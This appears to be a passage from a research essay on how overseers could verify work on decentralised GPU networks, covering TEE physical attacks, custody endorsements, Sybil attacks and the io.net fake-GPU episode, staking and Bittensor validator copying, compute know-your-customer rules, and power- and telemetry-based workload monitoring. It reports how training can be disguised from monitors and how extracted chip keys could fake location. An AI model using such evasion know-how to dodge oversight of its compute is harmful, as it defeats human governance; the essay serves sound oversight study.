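Neither manufacturer plans to fix the problem in existing processors. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot repair the memory protection with an update, so the weakness will remain for the life of the hardware.

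Intel introduced the weakness when it moved SGX from personal computers to servers. The older version protected memory more strongly but covered at most 512 megabytes. Server versions cover up to a terabyte, and Intel gave up some protection to reach that size at an acceptable speed. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) rejects the manufacturers' excuse, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to guard against. Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied in the comments that TEEs are mainly useful against hostile software, and that real physical protection needs the tamper-proofing found in the special-purpose devices banks use for their keys.

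Schneier has a point about how companies have sold the technology, but both manufacturers had stated the exclusion in technical papers by 2021. Networks that admitted any machine with a valid report were relying on a guarantee that neither manufacturer had given.

### How the networks responded

Phala (2025), whose Dstack software was among the TEE.fail team's targets, told customers on the day of the disclosure that they were safe and did not need to do anything. It said that it ran its servers in professionally managed data centres with biometric access and video surveillance, and that customers could check that their work ran only on approved processors. With this statement, Phala conceded that attestation cannot show where a machine is or who has physical access to it.

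Secret lets machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without individual approval, because Microsoft vouches for them with its signature. Any other machine needs a place on an approved list or a vote by the network's members.

The WireTap researchers had advised networks not to let arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes. According to the June 2026 essay, every network that published a response either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

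He works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, and he recommends Phala's system, which Ritual uses. He says the problem applies to Ritual too. Chuang and colleagues also observed a move towards location checks and lists of approved processors. However, the conclusion covers only networks that responded in public, and he does not list Targon, whose providers are anonymous by design.

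### Finding someone to vouch for the machine

The main remedies add a custody endorsement, a signed statement about who holds a particular machine. They differ mostly in who signs it.

| Remedy | Who vouches | Which machines | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's certificates | Microsoft | Azure's own | In use |
| Google's host registry | Google | Google's Intel TDX machines | In use |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or someone signing for the owner | Intel servers | Early tools; the format is still a draft |
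| Proof of Cloud, witness level | Members of an alliance | Machines the members have checked | Operating on a small scale |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is the most general manufacturer-backed scheme. The owner collects its machines' identity numbers, which Intel's reports already include, and signs a statement for each machine saying that it belongs to a named organisation. A checker first verifies the report as usual, then looks for an endorsement with the same number. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) recommends that the endorsement identify the owner by an internet domain name. An overseer who saw the endorsement would then know which organisation to contact, rather than having only a public key.

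Intel does not vouch for the machine's owner. Bronk and colleagues state that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and they leave each user to decide which signers to accept. Someone with a server in a garage could sign a correctly formatted endorsement of that server with a valid signature, but a checker would have no reason to rely on the endorsement.

An endorsement can also stay valid after it stops being true. The draft requires an expiry date but sets no maximum period, and Intel's software defaults to five years. One example in the draft runs from June 2026 to June 2031. The format has no built-in way to cancel a single endorsement. If the operator resets the machine, it gets a new number and the old endorsement no longer matches, but a dishonest operator would not do this. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a data centre working with an attacker could let an endorsed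 machine leave the building, and the machine would keep passing checks until the endorsement expired or someone updated the inventory.

The scheme has advanced since June, when the essay's author wrote that Intel had not yet released the tools. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, the moderator Benny_Intel had announced a first program that could only extract machines' identity numbers. The draft of 23 July refers to one Intel program that generates endorsements and another that checks them. By September, Sakurai had written that Intel was shipping the scheme with its attestation software. The draft is still a work in progress and expires in January 2027.

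Google has also fixed the problem in the basement example for customers who know to check. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry where anyone can look up a machine's identity number. A matching entry gives the machine's region and the date when Google last issued its attestation certificates. Flashbots, a company that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the lookup to its checks but would prefer Intel's scheme because any hosting company could use it.

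Proof of Cloud is meant for cases where the company that owns the hardware cannot or will not sign. At its first level, people confirm that a particular host controls a particular machine. According to *Proof of Cloud*, several independent members of the alliance must approve each machine before its number goes into a permanent public register.

When Phala promoted the project in October 2025, it said that anyone could confirm the location of every node and detect relocated hardware immediately. According to the June 2026 essay, however, only the human witnesses were operating by then, and outsiders could not search the register. A second level based on cryptographic evidence and a third with continuous monitoring were still only planned. Checking each processor in person is also slow, so witnesses would have struggled to keep up with a run like Pluralis-8B, whose machines kept joining and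 leaving.

The planned second level uses Data Center Execution Assurance, a method that Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach helped to design. It combines the processor's report with evidence from a separate security chip in the server, which the data centre's owner has certified. Unlike Intel's scheme, it also checks the software that manages the virtual machine, so it suits networks where a stranger runs that software. It still relies on the data centre's owner to be honest about where the server is.

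Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not need the separate chip. An organisation signs the identity numbers of its own machines, whichever company made the processors, and can withdraw a signature without waiting for the manufacturer. In his tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds, while getting a report from the separate chip reportedly takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. His threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so an organisation could tamper with its servers and still pass the check. Sakurai works for Acompany, a Japanese confidential computing company.

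### Hardware that would need no voucher

If a machine were secure even against its owner, endorsements would be unnecessary. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort described in the June 2026 essay, is working on chips with open designs that outsiders could inspect without destroying them. Instead of storing its signing key, a chip would regenerate it when needed from tiny irregularities in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy.

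The essay originally called extraction physically impossible, but was revised after a reader objected that designers can only intend to make it infeasible under stated assumptions. Neither the signing device nor the full processor is close to production. The signing device alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study.

Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project, runs AI inference on people's own Apple computers. Apple's security chip holds the keys, and Apple's device management service helps attest the machine. However, the operating system, rather than encrypted memory, keeps the owner from accessing the work. The essay compares this barrier's strength to that of a hardened software container, and notes that Eigen Labs runs the central coordinator. Darkbloom therefore admits home machines, but it gives weaker protection than server TEEs and still depends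 on both Apple and Eigen Labs.

### Whether such a network is still permissionless

Every current custody remedy relies on a party that the network was supposed to do without, such as a cloud company, a hosting firm or an alliance of witnesses. If that party lies or makes a mistake, the attestation loses its value.

One reader of the June essay complained that it first explains why nobody should trust TEEs and then recommends trusting a few cloud companies. The author replied that the two positions are consistent, because the attacks show that TEEs fail when an attacker holds the machine, and a cloud company's endorsement is evidence that no attacker does. This resolves the apparent contradiction, but the customer now depends on the company's physical security and honesty.

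The author defines a permissionless network as one where anyone can produce a valid endorsed attestation and take part, and admits that a stricter definition would exclude endorsements. Another reader argued that gatekeeping need not concentrate power, since existing members could vote on newcomers under fair rules, and that without a filter, one person could pose as many participants.

A network that requires endorsements is not permissionless for providers, because an endorsement is a form of approval. Someone with a suitable server at home cannot join until another party vouches for it. Customers may still be able to rent without approval, and requiring endorsements may be a good way to run a network.

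Secret's rule for Azure is only an apparent exception. Anyone who rents an Azure machine can join without asking Secret, but Microsoft owns the hardware and decides whom to accept as a customer, so Microsoft is the real provider. A network made up entirely of such machines would have open rules, but Microsoft would own all of its hardware.

An overseer would benefit somewhat from that concentration. The essay treats government pressure on cloud companies as a threat to users, noting that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are secret demands for records, in 2023. An overseer with legal powers could apply the same pressure to learn which account rented a machine and when. The company still could not read the protected memory, and an endorsement of its custody would not show what program the renter runs.

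## Pseudonyms, reputation, deposits and identity checks

An endorsement of custody ties a machine to a named organisation. Most open networks identify participants only by public keys, and try to keep the keys' owners honest through reputations and deposits. Governments have instead considered requiring anyone who rents out processors to identify their customers.

### One party with many names

Anyone can generate another public key for free and use it as a new name, so one party can pose as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a network can prevent this without a central authority. Its model network is easier to defend than the real internet, because every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else, but participants still see only names. Two parties with different names can show that they are separate only by doing something together that one party could not do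 alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same minute.

Douceur proved four limits on tests of this kind.

| How the network admits a name | How many names one attacker can present |
|---|---|
| Every applicant solves a puzzle at the same moment | 100, if the attacker has 100 times the resources of the weakest member |
| Applicants solve puzzles at different times | Any number |
| Existing members vouch for newcomers | Any number, once the attacker controls enough names to do the vouching |
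| Members vouch, but test newcomers at different times | 100, if there are 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs ten of them |

The first limit does especially little to restrict attackers on a compute network, where the weakest provider may have one gaming card and the strongest a whole data centre. Douceur concluded that no large network could meet the conditions these tests require, and that only an authority that certifies identities can rule out the attack.

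Such an authority can be easy to overlook. Some of the systems Douceur discusses identify computers by internet address or by a key built into the hardware, so they rely on whoever hands out the addresses or makes the chips. An overseer who counted machines by the processor numbers in AMD's attestation reports would rely on AMD in the same way. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that a certifying authority gives each party only one certificate.

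Another approach lets people register extra names but gives them no advantage from doing so. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues report that in their model, where dishonest machines want payment for accepted results, adding more dishonest machines does not change the outcome.

### What a good name is worth

A reputation is a record of past behaviour attached to a name. It deters cheating only if losing the name leaves the provider worse off, and a provider who can return under a new key loses only the advantages of the old one. A network that relies on reputation therefore has to treat newcomers, including honest ones, worse than established members. BOINC, for example, checks every job from a new machine but few jobs from a machine with a long record.

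A pseudonym can also be transferred to someone else, as the Covenant-72B team noted about the identities in its run. A buyer would get the pseudonym's track record along with its key.

The larger problem for an overseer is that a provider's reputation doesn't show whether its workloads were legitimate. Renters judge providers on price, speed and uptime, so a provider who served a stolen model for a month without interruption could earn an excellent rating from the customer who ordered it.

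### Fake processors on io.net

In April 2024, an incident at io.net, a compute marketplace built on the Solana blockchain, showed how free names can expose a list of machines to fake entries. The company was about to issue its own coin, and people expected to receive some for connecting GPUs. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, chief executive Ahmad Shadid said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect.

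Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes how a Solana project's machine count shrank. Reports had put the network at more than half a million machines. The company ran tests and declared 120,000 of them verified, then found that people had gamed that number too. It settled on about 12,000 real, active GPUs, so the original count was at least 40 times too high and the first verified count was about ten times too high.

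io.net spent several days blocking fake devices. This disrupted the service, and Shadid warned that supply might be low while real providers reconnected. He called the episode a "painful lesson" but kept the coin's launch on schedule and announced a second rewards programme for May.

All these figures come from a company answering its critics, and Protos notes that outsiders had found its numbers hard to verify. Another executive said the network served tens of thousands of compute hours a month. If he meant GPU-hours, customers were using very little of the network, since 12,000 GPUs could supply 8.6 million a month, and most of the machines, real or fake, were apparently there to earn coins.

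An overseer who relied on io.net's listing would have searched for hundreds of thousands of GPUs that did not exist. The purge made the list more accurate, but the list still left out GPUs whose owners had never connected them.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit, or stake, makes a name expensive to lose. Suppose cheating on a job saves a provider g, the network catches a cheat with probability q, and a cheat who is caught loses the savings and a deposit S. Honesty pays if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

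q × S > (1 − q) × g

Dividing by q gives the smallest deposit that works:

S > g × (1 − q) ÷ q

| Chance of catching a cheat | Deposit needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 1% | More than 99 |
| 0.1% | More than 999 |

A network can thus save on checking by demanding larger deposits. Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo (2026), in *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies*, derive a more detailed version for a network that also pays less for poor results:

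deposit ≥ (computing cost saved − reward lost through poor quality) ÷ (share of deposit forfeited × chance of detection)

If cheating saves $1 of computing but lowers the reward by 40 cents, and the network catches one cheat in 100 and takes half of the deposit, the provider must deposit at least $120 for cheating to be unprofitable. No deposit is necessary if cheating costs the provider more in lost rewards than it saves.

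The formula assumes that nobody successfully challenges honest work and that dishonest validators hold less than a third of the coins at stake. Barbaccia and colleagues also rely on a public registry that lets the network identify which model is running, separately from whether its output is correct. An overseer would want such a registry, but the paper assumes it exists. The paper acknowledges that weak checking raises the required deposit, which makes it harder for honest people to join.

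### Withheld earnings as the deposit

To avoid that barrier, Lin and Zhang proposed an inference network in October 2026 that would hold back each payment for a few days. A provider caught cheating during that time would lose everything it was owed. The held-back payments serve as the deposit, so providers don't need much money to join.

They assume that a cheat keeps the savings even if an audit exposes it, and that cheating on a job never gains more than the job's price. A provider who completes 2,000 jobs a day and waits seven days for payment has 14,000 payments at risk. If audits detect 90 per cent of the cheating they examine, repeating about one job in 6,300 is enough. The average loss from cheating once would be:

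(1 ÷ 6,300) × 0.9 × 14,000 ≈ 2 payments

This is twice the most the cheat could gain. A provider with ten times as many jobs would have ten times as much money at risk, and the auditor could check one-tenth the share of its jobs. Either provider would therefore need only about one audit every three days.

A new key has no withheld earnings to lose, so the network would always audit its first job, require a deposit of about a ninth of one payment, and then audit less often as the key's unpaid earnings grew. A cheat would therefore gain nothing by starting again with a new key. At 2,000 jobs a day, the network would repeat about 21 jobs to audit each new key.

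The scheme needs someone who will reliably withhold the money, auditors who do not collude with providers, and earnings that are worth something. Lin and Zhang present BeeNet, a small network, as an early example. BeeNet holds earnings for seven days and pays in internal credits, and its operator performs the audits. Lin and Zhang could not confirm how the system works internally.

### Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B

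A training run is harder to audit this way because participants can work differently from one another. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, which pays participants for improving the model instead of checking each calculation. They first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the training of Covenant-72B later used a version of it.

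After each round of training, a validator tries out a participant's uploaded changes to the weights on a random sample of text and calculates:

score = prediction error before the changes − prediction error after them

A positive score means the changes helped. Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator has time to test only a few participants in each round (five in the first run). It therefore ranks the tested participants against each other and keeps a running rating for everyone, similar to a chess rating.

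Participants can see each other's uploads, so someone could copy another's work or submit the same work under several names. To counter this, Gauntlet assigns each name its own portion of the training data. The validator then checks whether an upload improves the model more on the assigned data than on random data, much as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's test of training logs looks for extra improvement on text just used for training. Each check scores plus one if it does and minus one if it does not, and Gauntlet multiplies the participant's rating by a running average of these scores. Over time, a participant who ignores the assigned data averages about zero and earns almost nothing.

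The validator also quickly checks many more participants to see whether their uploads arrived on time and in the right format, and whether their copies of the model match the current one. Each failure cuts a participant's running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its starting value.

Gauntlet squares the final scores before dividing the reward, which makes it unprofitable to split hardware among many names. It does this without finding out who owns the names. If scores rose in proportion to hardware, ten GPUs under one name would score 10 and count as 100, while the same GPUs under ten names would score 1 each and count as 10 in total. In the first run, only the 15 best participants' changes went into the model each round.

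Lidin and colleagues concede that some harmful contributions may escape detection and that one bad update can do damage before a participant's rating falls. To limit such damage, Covenant-72B rescaled each set of changes so that no participant could dominate the average.

Gauntlet, by design, lets participants use better software or more data than the instructions specify. A good score is therefore evidence that a participant did useful training, but not that they ran a particular program. The score also does not depend on whether anyone is allowed to train the model, so a change that lowered the prediction error would earn the same reward even if the starting weights were stolen.

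### Who scores the scorers

Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, where validators are also paid and so can profit from cheating. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains how the ledger combines their scores. Under the rules it describes, 41 per cent of a subnet's new coins went to miners, 41 per cent to validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner. Roughly every 72 minutes, the ledger calculates a middle score for each miner, giving more weight to validators with more coins at stake, and lowers any higher score to that level. For example, if validators with 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the stake score a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the middle score is 0.3 and the 0.8 counts only as 0.3. Validators earn more when their scores agree with this consensus.

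This makes it hard for a small group to inflate a friend's score, but it also rewards validators for copying. Scores on the ledger are public, and testing miners costs money. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, reports that some validators copied other validators' scores instead of testing miners and earned at least as much as honest validators.

Opentensor's remedy was to have validators publish a hash of their scores and reveal the scores later, so that a copier would have only old ones to copy. It simulated a copier with 5 per cent of the stake, using past data from 30 subnets. On 20 of them, the copier earned less than the typical validator when the delay was long enough, between 1.2 and 22.8 hours. But validators also keep 18 per cent of the earnings of people who lend them coins, so copying stays worthwhile unless the copier's return falls below 82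 per cent of the typical one, which did not happen on any subnet. Such copiers will probably persist, according to the working paper. Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new miners. Subnet owners can now choose whether to use the delay, according to Bittensor's documentation.

The same paper briefly considers collusion among validators, miners and subnet owners. It suggests inserting occasional tests with known answers and making the penalty for failure inversely proportional to how often the tests occur. If one task in 100 were a test, the penalty would have to be around 100 times the gain from cheating, in line with the deterrence condition. Opentensor left this idea for later.

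Collusion is a more serious problem if a few parties hold most of the stake. *BitTensor* (2020), the network's original design paper, assumes that honest participants hold more than half of the stake. Lui and Sun analysed data on 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets up to February 2025 and found that, in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets were enough to form a majority of the stake. Miners' pay was also more closely related to their own stake than to how well validators rated them.

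These figures call for caution. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end just before Bittensor changed how it divides coins among subnets. Miners' stake and pay could be correlated partly because successful miners keep their earnings staked. The wallet counts don't show how many people were involved, since one person can own many wallets. Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet, but a large holder could evade the cap by splitting coins among several wallets.

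### Whether a deposit could serve an overseer

If a provider runs a restricted model as ordered, the network's audits will pass it. The probability of detection, q, is then zero, so no deposit is large enough to meet the deterrence condition.

Suppose an overseer had some other way to detect restricted models that worked 1 per cent of the time, and the network withheld a week's earnings as a deposit from a provider with eight B200s. At the price Cruz gives, about $50 an hour, the deposit would be $8,400. By the deterrence condition, this would discourage the provider only if running the model brought in less than about $85 extra. A renter who badly wanted a restricted model could easily pay more than that.

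Lin and Zhang avoid large deposits in their formula by assuming that a cheating provider gains only the computing it saves. They acknowledge that this assumption fails if the provider can profit in other ways, such as by selling customers' questions. It also fails for a restricted model, because the model's value to the people who run it is unrelated to the price of the GPU time.

Someone must also be able and willing to take the deposit. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the team behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the team accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of punitive actions, of suspending payments to its subnets, and of keeping authority over a network that was supposed to be decentralised. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he cannot suspend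 such payments.

The dispute affects whom an overseer would approach about a restricted model. If one person can cut off a subnet, the overseer can go to that person. If Steeves is right about his own powers, the overseer would have to persuade others, probably whoever holds a majority of the stake. Those people own coins that become more valuable as the network attracts business, and validators and subnet owners receive a share of the coins from the subnet they would be asked to punish.

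A regulator could also require a deposit by law and decide for itself when to keep it. As with declarations, though, it would first need to know who should pay.

### Checking customers' identities

Banks must establish a customer's identity before opening an account. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending this duty to companies that supply computing power. The US government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary developers. Providers would identify customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. A government could then cut off customers who had already started using the computing power, which a ban on selling chips would not allow.

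*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes identity checks among the tools for an international pause in AI development. It compares them to income tax that an employer withholds before paying wages, and treats audits as a separate step because rules that nobody verifies invite evasion. For the eight leased GPUs in the earlier example, an identity check alone would give the overseer a person to question about the 12 unexplained days, but not an independent account of what the machine did.

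The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule of this type on 29 January 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that US cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify and document customers' identities. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal rested on two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

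US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but the Commerce Department does not count renting out the same chips over the internet as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the department require licences for remote access and penalise violations. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

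The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It had not become law by 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Networks with no company to ask

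The wording of these measures may cover more than conventional cloud companies. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the proposed rule's definition of an infrastructure product, which covers any service that supplies computing resources on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". A GPU rented out on Akash seems to fit. The provider, at least if a US person, would then have to verify the customer's identity, even if the provider is an individual renting out one gaming card and knows the customer only by a public key.

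The definition seems to leave out two other cases. A company that answers questions from a fixed model offers predefined software, so it could serve a restricted model without being an infrastructure provider. In a run like Covenant-72B, participants contribute to a shared task rather than renting their machines to customers.

The House bill also defines remote access broadly. The official summary on Congress Docket describes it as a foreign person's access, over any network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is, so it could apply without a cloud company. The Senate version is narrower, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure should be wider. Under either text, someone would have to find out whether a renter was foreign, which a public key does not show. The bill also controls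 who uses the chips, so it would not stop a US customer from running a stolen model.

An overseer may still find companies that provide services to a network no company runs. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a US internet company, according to Lidin and colleagues. Cloudflare presumably had account and billing records, even though participants could join the training run without giving their names. Those records might identify the participants, but not the machines they used, and another network could exchange its updates differently.

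### Privacy and access

Identity checks reduce the privacy of people who are doing nothing wrong. On a blockchain network, connecting a key to a legal name exposes every payment that key has ever made, because the ledger is public and permanent. Whoever collects the names must also keep them safe. Protos reports that attackers exploited a leak of user IDs in the io.net incident. Supporters of identity checks can reply that ordinary cloud companies already collect customers' names and card numbers and need not publish them. This is a good answer for marketplaces like Vast.ai, but on Akash someone would have to start collecting information that no one holds now.

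The other objection is that identity checks could limit access. Many people use open networks because they can't afford a large cloud company or because one has turned them away, and some have no identity documents that a foreign firm would accept. Small providers would also have to pay for the checks, a cost that a large company can spread over millions of customers.

Egan and Heim's threshold, the usual reply to both objections, would exempt small users, but it works only if the network can tell when several accounts belong to one customer. Suppose the duty began at 10^23 FLOP. A machine with eight H100s provides less than a tenth of that in a month, so a customer who rented one for a month would be exempt. A customer who rented 20 through separate accounts would also appear exempt, because each account would fall below the threshold. Linking those accounts to one customer would require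 identifying even the small renters the threshold was meant to exempt.

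## Undeclared work and undeclared machines

Identity checks, like technical checks, cannot reveal undeclared work or machines that never join a network. Researchers have therefore proposed looking for both directly, by measuring chips, monitoring their connections and tracking them from the factory. Almost all of these proposals assume that the machines are in a data centre whose address and owner the inspector knows.

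### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a chip is running without reading its code or data. Training differs physically from inference. Training a model on a text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training also corrects the weights.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. They used these readings to train a classifier to distinguish ML training from everything else. They tested it on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. When they left one type out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that type, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Three of the nine were consumer models, so the method could in principle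 work on volunteers' machines.

But whoever controls the machine's software can forge the readings. This is a problem for an overseer monitoring the hardware's owner, though not for a cloud company monitoring its own customers, who don't control the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari say that such an overseer would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, sign them and start only approved monitoring software. An overseer on an open network would need the same protection, since the provider owns the machine and may be working with the renter.

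In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) bypassed the owner's software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They recorded it running 17 open language models and 25 other jobs, taking 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The update to the weights was the easiest part of training to recognise. Someone has to visit the machine to fit the probe, and the method probably requires continuous monitoring on site.

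A power meter on a whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects large training runs by the rhythm of their power use, which rises while the GPUs calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. The rhythm drifts when a GPU slows down or overheats, so the method tracks it instead of looking for a fixed frequency. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough. Other equipment with a similar cycle can cause false detections.

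| Study | What it measures | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU | 98.2% of classifications correct |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one GPU's power cables | 930 recordings from one H200 | 97% correct, on models new to the program |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power drawn by a whole data centre | Simulated data only | At least 96% of training runs found, with 1% false alarms |

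All three teams also tested attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for one of four disguises, until an extra rule raised it to at least 98 per cent. In the data-centre simulations, the best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and the best one in the simulations required about two to four times as much computation for the same result.

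In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Later studies give such rates, but only for a single GPU and for simulated data centres. False alarms could be a problem in practice. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. At that rate, if an overseer watched 10,000 GPUs and none were training, about 300 would be flagged at any moment.

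Even correctly labelling a workload as training or inference may not help much on a rental network, where training is one of the main things customers pay for. The label doesn't show how large the model is or whether anyone has restricted it. A machine serving a stolen model would be correctly classified as doing inference. Classification is most useful where a rule forbids all training on a machine, such as in a data centre licensed only to serve models.

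### Comparing a machine with its declaration

In November 2026, Kimpson published a test that addresses exclusivity more directly. The inspector records the current the GPU draws while doing its declared work. A program learns what these recordings look like and later flags any five-second stretch that looks different. The program needs no examples of forbidden work, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how someone might disguise it.

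Kimpson tried this on one H200. The declared work was inference and idling, and the hidden work was training a small model with 168 million parameters. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

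At that rate, there would be about 82 false alarms per GPU over a 30-day lease, or about 650 for a machine with eight GPUs. One false alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but somebody would have to investigate every alarm.

The method depends on the quality of the original recordings. If the inspector forgets to record one of the permitted jobs, the monitor raises constant alarms during that job, which makes the mistake obvious. But the monitor may miss hidden training, with no sign of a problem, if the operator corrupts the recordings. Inspectors can run a known training job to see whether the monitor flags it, but this exposes only some of these failures.

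A monitor like this could help show whether the eight leased GPUs in the earlier example were idle during the 12 unexplained days. It is less clear whether the monitor could distinguish the declared training job from a second one, because Kimpson's declared work included no training. He also didn't test whether it would detect a second model served alongside the declared one.

Checks on declared work also help limit undeclared work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter limits hidden computation much more tightly if the verifier can also repeat the declared work.

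### Watching and limiting connections

GPUs that work together exchange large amounts of data, so a verifier can also check the traffic between them. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that record a random sample of the traffic between chips or servers. The verifier would compare the sample with what the declared job should have sent, which requires either unencrypted traffic or the key. Tapping every link would provide the strongest check, but some links are inside the chip's package, so manufacturers would have to redesign their hardware.

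One proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip to inspect the chip's memory and control which other chips it can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

They consider limits on connection speed especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. Text takes only a few bytes per token, while a full set of corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A suitable limit would therefore let the chips serve text to users but prevent them from contributing efficiently to a larger training run. The inspector would need physical access to the chips but would not need to see any code.

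Methods that reduce traffic between sites, such as DiLoCo, make this kind of limit less effective. Volunteers trained Pluralis-8B over ordinary internet connections, so a limit strict enough to stop them might also interfere with normal internet use. An overseer would also have to know which connections to limit.

Traffic might also help detect customers who split a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies might do this by pooling their records of how much data machines exchange and which addresses they contact. On a rental network like Akash, those records would be scattered among individual providers, if anyone kept them at all.

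### Counting and locating chips

All of these measurements require a known machine. To check completeness, an overseer also has to find the unknown ones. Scher and Thiergart favour keeping track of chips because few companies make them, and because finding the largest data centres is not enough now that many small ones can train a model together.

Their simplest method is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start immediately if the owners let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and might exempt people who own only a few. Chips already sold are harder to cover, but the verifier could still locate many of them.

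Location checks might replace some visits. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays along the route can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Replies to several servers narrow down its location.

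Of the technical proposals, this one best suits an open network because nobody has to visit the machine. But it depends on the secret key in the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and TEE.fail has already extracted a comparable key from an Intel server processor with cheap equipment. Even a successful check would reveal only the chip's region, not its owner or what it is doing.

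A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply. An overseer would notice the missing reply only with a register of every chip that should be answering. Rahman and Tajdari observe that proposals of this kind generally leave out consumer hardware. A register of data-centre chips would therefore include the B200s that trained Covenant-72B but miss most of the machines behind Pluralis-8B.

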